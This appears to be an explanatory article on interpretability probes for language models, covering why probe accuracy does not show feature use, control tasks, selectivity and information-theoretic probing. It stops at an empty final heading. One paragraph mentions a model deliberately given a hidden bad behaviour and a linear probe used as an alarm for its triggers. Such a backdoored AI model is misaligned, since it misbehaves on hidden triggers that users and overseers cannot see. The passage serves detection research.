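# Why Probe Accuracy Does Not Show That a Language Model Uses a Feature

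## What a probe measures and what it is asked to prove

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property of a text, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a statement, from the numbers a language model computes while it processes that text. Probes take little compute to train, work on almost any neural network, and often score above 90 per cent. Such a score shows that the classifier can extract the property from the model's internal numbers. Early papers often treated it as evidence that the model relies on the property, a separate claim that needs a different kind of experiment.

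### The numbers inside a language model

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, usually with more information from the surrounding sentence. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

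Experiments on probes mostly use three kinds of model. ELMo, introduced in *Deep contextualized word representations* (2018), is a recurrent model, which processes a sentence one token at a time and carries a running state along. Two of its layers run left to right and predict the next token, and two run right to left and predict the previous one. BERT, introduced in *BERT* (2018), is a transformer, which processes all the tokens of a text together. It is trained to predict hidden words from the context on both sides. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it has to predict 15 per cent of tokens. GPT-style models, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, are also transformers, but they predict each token only from the tokens to its left.

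In a transformer, the vector at each position is a running total. A layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, write the total after layer ℓ as

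h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the total, whatever one layer contributes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The activation being probed can therefore contain information that no later computation uses.

### Training and scoring a probe

The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), who studied image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers, which can be put in many places at once without disturbing what they measure. To probe a language model, a researcher runs labelled sentences through it, stores the activations from one layer, and trains a classifier on them. The model's own weights stay frozen.

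The simplest version is the linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write as

softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the activation, A is a matrix with one row per label (45 rows for their set of English part-of-speech tags), and b holds one constant per label. A label's score is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, with weights from the label's row of A, plus the label's constant. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Training adjusts A and b to give the correct labels high probability. With two labels, only the difference between the two rows matters, and this difference is a single direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the higher the probability of one of the labels.

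An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activation and the labels. It is separate from the MLP blocks inside a transformer, though it shares their design. It can fit patterns that a weighted sum cannot, which helps if the model stores a property in a complicated way but makes it harder to tell what the model computed from what the probe computed.

Researchers score a probe on a held-out test set of examples not used in training. Splitting the data at random sometimes makes the test too easy. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built ten probing tasks for models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. One task was to tell whether the main verb is in the past or present tense. They used 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, with no main-verb form appearing in both sets, so that a probe could not score well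 by memorizing that "walked" is past tense.

The resulting accuracy must be compared with a baseline. The least demanding is the majority-class baseline, which always guesses the most common label. It scores 50 per cent in the tense task, where both labels are equally common, but it can score far higher in other tasks. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT to label names of people, places and so on, with 93.5 per cent accuracy. Most words are not names, so the majority-class baseline already scores 86.1 per cent. The probe removed a little over half of the baseline's errors, which is respectable but less impressive than 93.5 per cent accuracy suggests.

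A tougher comparison is the untrained-network baseline, where the researcher trains the same probe on a network of the same design whose weights are still random. On the tense task the results of Conneau and colleagues were:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on tense |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority class) | 50.0 |
| Word statistics of the sentence | 77.7 |
| Average of ready-made word vectors | 89.1 |
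| Recurrent network with random weights | 89.2 |
| Same network, trained to translate English into French | 89.5 |

The probe identified the tense of the main verb with 89.5 per cent accuracy from the trained translation network and 89.2 per cent from the random one. Both results are far above the 50 per cent baseline, but the difference between them suggests that training added little. The random network received ready-made word vectors as input, and those already reflect tense. The test sentences also made the task easier, because in 95.2 per cent of them the tense of the main verb was also the most common tense in the sentence. Training helped more when the probe had to name the sequence of top-level phrases in a sentence, where accuracy was 71.8 per cent with the random network and 81.9 per cent with the trained one.

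Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found a similar effect for parts of speech. When the probe was trained on all the labelled data, an untrained recurrent network came within 3 points of their best trained model. With 1 per cent of the data, it fell below every trained model, and even below the rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. Their explanation is that a random network preserves the identity of neighbouring words fairly well, and a large probe with plenty of examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. To check this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word, and these did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. So much of the probe's accuracy on the untrained network came from what the probe had learned from its own training labels.

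### Three claims that one accuracy has to carry

People use probe results to support three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The property is decodable: a stated class of probe predicts it from the activations better than a baseline does.
2. The result reflects the activations, and not what the probe learned by itself from the labels.
3. The model uses the property: if one changes the property in the activations, the model's behaviour changes in the way the property predicts.

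A property can be decodable and still go unused. For example, someone who studied a few thousand supermarket receipts could learn to tell, fairly reliably, which shoppers have a baby at home, because they buy nappies and formula milk. But the till uses only the prices to calculate the total. If the nappies were replaced with a bottle of wine at the same price, the guess about the baby would change and the total would not. The guess also depends partly on what the person has learned about nappies, since the receipt does not state that the shopper has a baby.

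Decodability is a weak claim, and it means little unless one specifies the class of probe. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it, since it is computed entirely from that layer. Yet linear probes tend to do better in deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 77 to 51 per cent over six successive blocks with the same number of features, because the information became easier to extract with a weighted sum, even though it did not increase. Hewitt and Liang note that if an activation preserves its input completely, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For this reason, they also test their probes on random word labels, which a probe can only memorise.

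Even a probe that passes such a test does not show that the model uses the feature. Belinkov (2021), in the survey *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limit to the design of the experiment. The probe is trained separately from the model, and once the researcher has stored the activations, the model's own task plays no further part. Suppose a model judges whether film reviews are positive, and a probe identifies parts of speech from its activations. Even perfect probe accuracy would not show whether the model would judge any review differently without that information. Belinkov notes that early work largely assumed that probe accuracy was evidence of use, and some of it held that linear probes reveal the features a network uses.

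Language models sometimes do use the features that probes find. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject number (singular or plural) to adjust a language model's activations. The model then did better on sentences designed to test verb agreement. Probe accuracy alone can't show that a model uses a feature, because it can be just as high when the model doesn't.

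Barez and colleagues (2026) call this "The Probe Causality Problem" and give three ways in which an accurate probe can mislead. The probe may pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. The model's later layers may never use the information the probe reads. And a sufficiently flexible probe may fit noise. They recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which other experiments then have to test. They also describe using a probe as an alarm, where it hardly matters whether the model uses the feature. In a model that researchers had deliberately given a hidden bad behaviour, a linear probe scored inputs that trigger the behaviour above harmless ones more than 99 per cent of the time. That is enough for an alarm if it keeps working on new inputs, but it doesn't explain why the model misbehaves.

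### Changing an activation while the model runs

Researchers test whether a model uses a property by changing the activation partway through the computation, letting the remaining layers run, and checking whether the output changes. Three such interventions are common.

Projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along a chosen direction. For a direction w of length 1, the new activation is

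h' = h − (h·w)w

where h·w measures how far h extends along w. With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), h·w is 2 and h' is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along w. If w is the direction that a two-label linear probe depends on, that probe now gives the same answer for every token. Another probe may still find the property along some other direction, so methods of erasure often remove many directions in turn.

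Patching copies an activation, or only its component along a chosen direction, from the model's run on one input into its run on another. If the model then treats the second input as though it had the first one's property, the copied part contained something the model uses.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to an activation h, giving h' = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can come from a probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations of two groups of examples.

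None of these is conclusive on its own. Barez and colleagues note that a model may perform as well after a projection as before because it holds a second copy of the information elsewhere. Performance may also drop because the projection removed other things the model needed. Elazar and colleagues, who delete properties from BERT and measure how much its performance drops, had to build controls for this.

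### Three meanings of "selectivity"

One of those controls goes by the name of selectivity, a word with three meanings in the literature on probes.

Hewitt and Liang define control-task selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on labels assigned to words at random. Selectivity describes the probe, and measuring it involves no intervention on the model.

Elazar and colleagues use the term differently, and they warn readers of the clash in a footnote. After deleting a property, they give the model the true labels for that property, retrain the part of the model after the deletion, and check whether performance recovers. If it does, losing that one property is enough to account for the damage. A plainer name for this test is gold-label restoration.

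In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) define an intervention's selectivity as how little it disturbs properties other than the one it targets. They train separate probes for those other properties and compare the probabilities the probes give before and after the intervention. They divide the shift by the largest shift possible and subtract the result from 1 to get the score. If a probe for an untargeted property with two values goes from 90 per cent "plural" to 70 per cent, the shift is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so the score is about 0.78. They also measure completeness, which is how fully the intervention changed or removed the targeted property. Neither score is much use without the other, because an intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity and no completeness.

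Canby and colleagues say they use "selectivity" in Elazar's sense. Both are concerned with damage to things the intervention should have left alone, but they measure it differently. Gold-label restoration measures how well the model predicts words after some retraining, while intervention selectivity is calculated only from other probes, not from the model's output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) still reports the probe-based score, for Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia 70M. A high value is desirable in all three senses of selectivity, so they are easy to confuse.

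## Part of speech in ELMo: testing the probe on random word labels

Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can tag them well in two ways. It can detect something that the activations of nouns have in common, or it can identify the word and give the tag it had in the training data. Both methods produce high accuracy on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang built a task that only the second method can solve and measured how well probes do on it.

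### How to build the control task

The construction depends on the difference between word tokens and word types. "The dog chased the cat" has five tokens but, ignoring the capital letter, only four types, because "the" occurs twice. For part of speech, the steps are:

1. List every word type in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each type. Hewitt and Liang drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so that common tags stayed common.
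3. Give every token the tag that its type drew. If "dog" drew "adverb", it counts as an adverb in every sentence, in training and in testing.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on the same activations with these labels, and score it on the test sentences.

"Dog" and "cat" may now have unrelated tags, so the probe can't use what nouns have in common. It has to identify the word from its activation, and it must have stored that word's tag.

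A held-out test set normally exposes memorisation, because memorised answers don't help with new examples. Here, although the test sentences are new, most of their words appeared in training with the same tags. A probe that has memorised a tag for each word therefore does well on the test set. It would also do well on the real task by memorising the real tags. Conneau and colleagues avoided this problem in their tense task by using different verb forms in the training and test sets, but that is impossible with words like "the" and "of" in ordinary text.

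The probe can only guess the random labels of words that never occurred in training. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test tokens whose type occurred in training, plus the share whose type is new but whose label the probe guesses correctly. If 97 per cent of the test tokens had types that occurred in training and the probe guessed one in ten of the rest correctly, the maximum would be 97.3 per cent.

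### Equal accuracy, unequal memory

Hewitt and Liang took activations from the first recurrent layer of ELMo and trained their probes on 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated English corpus. Besides the linear probe, they used an MLP probe with one hidden layer,

softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where W₁ turns the activation into 1,000 numbers, g sets the negative ones to zero, and W₂ turns the result into 45 scores. (The formula leaves out the constants.) Another version had two hidden layers. The table gives results for these default probes and for some restricted ones.

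| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 1,000 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 10 | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

On real tags, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP are about equally accurate. On random tags, the linear probe labels 71.2 per cent of tokens correctly and the MLP 92.8 per cent. The MLP's 97.3 per cent on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, since the same probe does nearly as well when it can use only the identity of the word.

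The control task measures how much a probe could have memorised, not how it arrived at its answers on the real task. An MLP that can memorise may still have relied on something more general there, so the selectivity of 4.5 does not measure how many points ELMo contributed.

Hewitt and Liang compared the errors of ten linear probes and ten MLPs. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", where the corpus tags "rental" as an adjective. But they often labelled singular proper nouns ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probes did this much less. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the MLPs detected signs of plurality and of proper names separately, then combined them. If so, the combined category came from the probe.

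### What makes a probe memorise less

The lower half of the table shows the effect of shrinking the probe. For a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang replaced the matrix A with a product of two smaller matrices, so that all 45 scores were computed from ten weighted sums of the activation (a rank of 10). For the MLPs, they cut each hidden layer to ten units. The one-layer MLP's accuracy fell by 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 points on random ones. Ten numbers are enough for the real task because thousands of words share the same few patterns, whereas the probe has to store each word's random tag separately.

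Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for part of speech. Hewitt and Liang tried about 10 per cent and 1 per cent of the data. A probe can learn what marks a noun from a limited number of nouns, but it can learn a word's random tag only if that word appears in the training data. Part of the gain is automatic, because a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the highest control accuracy any probe can reach.

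Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also worked, but only at the right strength, and there was no obvious way to know that in advance. None of the methods worked over a broad range of settings.

Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, sets a random share of the inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step. With a share of 0.4, selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for the one-layer MLP and from 4.2 to 3.4 for the two-layer MLP, but rose from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear probe. Early stopping, which cuts training short, made little difference for part of speech, even when Hewitt and Liang lowered the limit from 100,000 training steps to 1,500.

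Researchers normally use such methods to close the gap between training and test accuracy. A probe that has memorised a tag for each word shows no such gap, because the memorised tags also work on the test sentences. A small gap is therefore no evidence that a probe has avoided memorising.

The results were less clear for a harder task, in which the probe has to find each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The dog chased the cat", the parent of "dog" is "chased". The counterpart of the linear probe here is a bilinear probe, which scores each candidate parent j of word i using the product hⱼᵀAhᵢ. Each word type is randomly assigned one of three rules as its label: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. The labels are rules rather than fixed positions because sentences vary in length.

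| Probe for tree edges | Real edges | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, dropout 0.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |

The paper's text gives the default bilinear probe a selectivity of 16.7, but its results table lists that figure for the version with dropout. So dropout more than doubled selectivity here, though it did not improve it for the part-of-speech MLPs. The most accurate edge probes were still MLPs. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear function cannot extract everything ELMo encodes about trees, and they accept that a researcher might sometimes prefer an MLP for this reason. Selectivity scores don't show how much accuracy to give up for higher selectivity, and later researchers began measuring probes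 in bits instead.

### When accuracy and selectivity rank the layers differently

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with a linear probe, but selectivity was higher for the second layer. The table also includes an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's trained word vectors. The scores on random tags are real accuracy minus selectivity.

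| Source of the activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 sits directly above the word vectors, and a probe can identify words more easily from it than from layer 2. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so it could explain layer 1's 0.6-point lead even if layer 1 represents grammar no better than layer 2. The control result makes this explanation plausible but does not prove it, because the control does not measure how much the real probe relied on word identity.

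An MLP probe scored 97.1 per cent on the untrained network and 97.0 per cent on layer 2, but its selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on layer 2. Word identities were therefore harder to read from the trained layer, although accuracy alone would suggest that training had added nothing.

Hewitt and Liang describe the advantage of layer 2 as consistent across all their probes and both tasks, but for tree edges, their bilinear probe's selectivity was higher on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2). The reversal is well supported only for part of speech.

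### Why a linear probe can still have high capacity

The 71.2 per cent accuracy on random tags is evidence that linear probes can learn a task by themselves, although they are often thought too simple to do so. This problem is worse in current models, which have wide activations that researchers often probe with only a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

Suppose there are N activations with d coordinates each, and every activation gets one of two labels, written as +1 or −1. A linear probe fits them all perfectly if it can find weights w and a constant b such that

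w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example i

There are N equations and d + 1 unknowns. If N is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution for any labels. In a plane, general position means that no three points lie on one line. A straight line can separate the two groups for any of the eight possible labellings of three such points. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the limit for that model is 4,097 examples. A linear probe trained on 2,000 of its activations in general position can always reach 100 per cent training accuracy, even if a coin toss decided every label.

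Capacity does not vanish above the limit. Of the 2ᴺ possible labellings, the number that a linear probe can separate is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For four points in a plane this gives 14 out of 16. When N is twice d + 1, exactly half of all labellings are still separable, and for Llama 3.1 8B that means 8,194 examples.

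Real activations tend to cluster, so they may not be in general position, but perfect fits are still common. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier reached zero training error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer. The labels were real, not random, so the property itself may have helped the classifier fit them. Whether or not it did, perfect fits are so common that training accuracy is useless as evidence.

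*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a linear probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 labelled prompts, which is an extreme case. The study scored the probe only on prompts left out of its training, penalised large weights, and repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to see how high the score could go by chance. These are sound precautions against overfitting, but they do not test for the kind of memorisation that worried Hewitt and Liang.

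### Random labels per example and per recurring word

If every example gets its own random label, nothing a probe learns in training can help it on the test set, so its test accuracy should be close to chance whatever its capacity. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to distinguish three classes. Their accuracy was between 69 and 91 per cent with the real labels and averaged 33.2 per cent with shuffled labels. A much higher average with shuffled labels would have pointed to a fault, such as test examples leaking into the training set. But even a probe that had memorised every word it saw would have scored about 33 per cent.

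Hewitt and Liang's labels are also random, but each one belongs to a word type that recurs in the test set, so the control tests memorisation. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used both arrangements on two Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In their tagging tasks, the training and test sets shared word types, so a control probe could score well by memorising their labels. In their tasks about the frequency of words and word sequences, no word or sequence appeared in both sets, and the control probes did worse than a constant guess at the average.

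This distinction is easily lost when the method is passed on. Barez and colleagues recommend control tasks as a standard for probing studies, but they describe them as random labels on inputs and omit the requirement that a repeated input keep the same label. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, credits its control to Hewitt and Liang and gives each test question a random answer from A to D. Unless questions repeat, any probe's held-out control accuracy will be about 25 per cent. Selectivity is then just accuracy on the real task minus chance, so it does not measure the probe's capacity to memorise.

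### A control for properties of whole sentences

Properties such as truth belong to whole statements, and each statement usually occurs only once, so a test for memorisation has to use something smaller that recurs. Wang and colleagues did this for subject-verb agreement, where the probe predicts from the start of a sentence whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Their control ties the label to the last token before the verb. A rule that uses only this token scores 84.7 per cent on the test set, against 66.9 per cent for always guessing the more common label, so this shortcut is worth ruling out.

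The recurring item can also be a position. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from models reasoning step by step and patched them into a run in which the same model had to answer at once. A linear probe then predicted which activations would make the answer correct. Early activations in a chain of reasoning succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along it was. They built two controls:

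- All activations at the same position get one fixed random label. This measures how well the probe can recognise positions and memorise a label for each.
- The real labels are shuffled among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, so this measures how far that rate alone would take the probe.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random successful activation above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is chance. Averaged over 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, the real probe scored 0.836, the fixed-label control 0.615 and the shuffled control 0.552. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. One probe, on a causal judgement task in Qwen 2.5 7B, failed with a score of 0.524, slightly below its fixed-label control.

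The same approach works for truth. Imagine 2,000 statements about 200 cities, made from ten sentence templates, with activations from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A control for memorised cities would go as follows:

1. Toss a coin for each city. If Lyon comes up "true", all ten statements about Lyon get that label, whatever they assert.
2. Train on the statements from eight templates and test on those from the other two, so that every city occurs in both sets but no statement does.
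3. Use the same layer, the same kind of probe, the same settings and the same number of examples as for the real labels.
4. Repeat with new coin tosses and average the results.

The probe has 4,097 adjustable numbers and only 200 labels to memorise, so control accuracy could be very high if the city is easy to read from the activations. Memorising a label for each city matters for the real task only if knowing the city helps to predict the answer, for example because most of the statements about Lyon are true. The researcher can prevent that by making half of each city's statements true, or by keeping all statements about a city in either the training set or the test set. The coin tosses also have to match the suspected shortcut, so a researcher testing whether the probe memorises templates would toss a coin for each template and let the templates recur in the test set.

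Another comparison uses no language model. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a classifier on counts of short character sequences in the text to see how well surface wording alone predicts the label. If such a classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no reason to think the model has computed anything beyond the wording.

Control tasks can expose problems other than memorisation. One of Nadaf's MLP probes predicted an object's colour from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, and was counted as correct if the right colour was among its top ten predictions. It scored 0.824 on the real labels and 0.882 on the control. There are few common colours, so ten predictions cover most of them. Nadaf rejected this probe and five similar ones, which would have looked convincing without the control.

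### Does control accuracy measure only the probe?

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the labels are random. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it would not change with the model that produced the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this on GPT-2, a small language model, and on a copy with all its parameters reset to random values. They compared a linear probe and an MLP probe with a prompting method, which trains a series of vectors placed before the text so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

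| Method | Trained GPT-2: real tags | Trained GPT-2: random tags | Reset GPT-2: real tags | Reset GPT-2: random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the parameters were reset, from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent for the MLP probe. It therefore depends on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations, as well as on the probe's capacity. Selectivity and accuracy on the reset model can also lead to conflicting judgements of a method. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.8 points, which would make it the worst. But its accuracy on the reset model is barely above the 12.6 per cent from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that prompting learns very little without the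 trained parameters.

The objection is correct, and it limits which comparisons are valid. If two probes receive the same activations, as in Hewitt and Liang's comparison of linear and MLP probes, any difference in control accuracy comes from the probes and their training. If the same probe receives activations from two layers, the difference reflects how easily words can be identified in each layer, which is how Hewitt and Liang interpreted their layer results. If both the probe and the activations change, the two effects cannot be separated. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report 96 per cent accuracy on real tags and 63 per cent on random ones for an MLP probe on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. The resulting selectivity of 33 equals that of the best linear probe on ELMo. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, a different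 corpus, and no more training steps for the control than for the real task, so the match is weak evidence that their MLP was as restrained.

For the same reason, negative selectivity does not show that a property is missing. Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity at every stage of training when they probed Pythia for a word's depth in the grammatical tree. Depth depends on the rest of the sentence, while the control label depends only on the word's identity, which is easier for the probe to decode. Accuracy on depth still rose steadily relative to the control during training.

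High selectivity makes it less likely that a probe's accuracy comes from memorised words, but it is no evidence that the model uses the property. If someone replaced ELMo's second layer with random numbers, ELMo could no longer predict words usefully, but the linear probe on the first layer would still score 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones.

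## Small or large probes: the same part-of-speech data measured in bits

Hewitt and Liang preferred small probes because a large one can memorise a tag for every word. The following year, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that researchers should instead use the most accurate probe they can train, however large. Both groups worked on part of speech, but they disagreed because they wanted to measure different things. This difference is easier to see in bits than in accuracy.

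### Why the most accurate probe gives the best estimate

Pimentel and colleagues define probing as estimating the mutual information between an activation and a label. Let T be the tag of a randomly chosen word and R its activation. The uncertainty about T, for someone who has not seen R, is the entropy

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of words with tag t. Sixteen equally common tags would have an entropy of 4 bits. The 16 tags in their English data are not equally common, and their entropy is 3.61 bits. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the average uncertainty left for someone who does know the activation. Mutual information is the difference:

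I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would take the true probability p of every tag given every activation. A probe supplies approximate probabilities q instead. Its average loss on held-out words, −log₂ q(t | r), estimates the cross-entropy H_q(T | R), which has two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + KL(p‖q)

The second part, the KL divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least as large as the true uncertainty, which gives

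I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

On English, their probe had a loss of 0.23 bits, so BERT's activations contain at least 3.61 − 0.23 = 3.38 bits of information about the tag. A smaller probe with a loss of 0.50 bits would show only that they contain at least 3.11 bits. Both lower bounds would be correct, but the first is closer to the actual amount, which doesn't depend on the probe. Under this definition, there is no reason to limit a probe's size as long as increasing it lowers the held-out loss.

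Hewitt and Liang asked whether high accuracy means that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is part of knowing a language.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the dichotomy by rearranging the same equation:

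H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p‖q)

They point out that the loss can be low because the activations contain a lot of information or because the KL divergence is small, which they interpret as the probe having learned the task. So when two sets of activations are compared, the one with the lower loss may simply suit the probe better. But a small KL divergence can't produce a low loss by itself. If the activations contained no information about the tags, no probe could get below H(T) on new data, so a loss of 0.23 bits does show that they contain some.

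### Why the activations contain no more than the sentence

Defining probing as estimating mutual information has an awkward consequence. As Alain and Bengio noted of layers, computation can't add information. This limit is called the data-processing inequality, and for the activations that BERT computes from a sentence S it means

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Suppose that two different sentences never produce the same activations. One could then, in principle, compute the sentence from its activations, so the inequality also holds in the other direction. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does.

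Pimentel and colleagues assumed that every activation is unique, reasoning that two such vectors are infinitesimally unlikely to be exactly equal. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved that different prompts to a GPT-style model produce different final activations at the last token with probability 1, if the starting weights are random and training takes a finite number of steps. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from all the activations at one layer by trying tokens at each position until one reproduces the activation.

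The proof covers untrained networks but not BERT, which reads in both directions. An untrained GPT-style model preserves all the information in its prompt, just as a trained one does, so the amount of information cannot explain what training adds. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and write that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the activations. They suggest that researchers instead define how easy a property is to extract, but they do not attempt a definition themselves.

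### How much context adds to the word

They do offer a baseline, the control function. Hewitt and Liang's control task keeps the activations and changes the labels. A control function c keeps the labels and replaces each activation with something simpler, in this case a fixed vector for the word, which is the same in every sentence. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

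Pimentel and colleagues estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages. They used two kinds of word vector, ready-made fastText vectors and "one-hot" vectors that started out random and were adjusted along with the probe. For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The table gives the estimates for four of the languages, in bits.

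| Language | H(T) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Gain over fastText | Loss with one-hot | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.82 |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 1.57 | 0.99 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.88 | 0.52 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the 11 languages, and its largest gain, in Korean, was 8.8 per cent of H(T). Context matters more for dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to its parent (such as "subject"). BERT beat fastText on these labels in every language, with gains from 1.2 per cent of H(T) in Turkish to 12.2 per cent in English.

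A true gain can't be negative, because the word can be recovered from the activation, so the negative values are estimation errors. Each loss overstates the true uncertainty by its own KL divergence, so the difference between two losses can be too high or too low. The two baselines show how large these errors are. If every word has its own vector, fastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word and so contain the same information about its tag. Yet the Tamil loss is 0.47 bits with fastText and 1.57 bits with one-hot vectors. The Tamil training set has only 6,329 words, and a probe can generalise from one fastText vector to similar ones but has to learn each one-hot vector from scratch. So even the largest probes measured how easy the tags were to learn from the available data, something Pimentel and colleagues had left undefined.

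Zhu and Rudzicz compared selectivity and gain as criteria for choosing a probe. They show that when both are measured in cross-entropy, their errors have nearly the same form, a difference between two KL divergences. They then trained probes in over 10,000 configurations on English, French and Spanish. Both criteria generally favoured small probes and a little weight decay, and both were lower when training stopped too early. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that the criteria "highly agree", but the rank correlations between them were only 0.16, 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. They consider these values high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of each criterion correlate just as weakly with each other (0.06 to 0.18). The results support the same rules of thumb under both criteria, but they do not show that both would select the same probe.

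### Counting the cost of the probe

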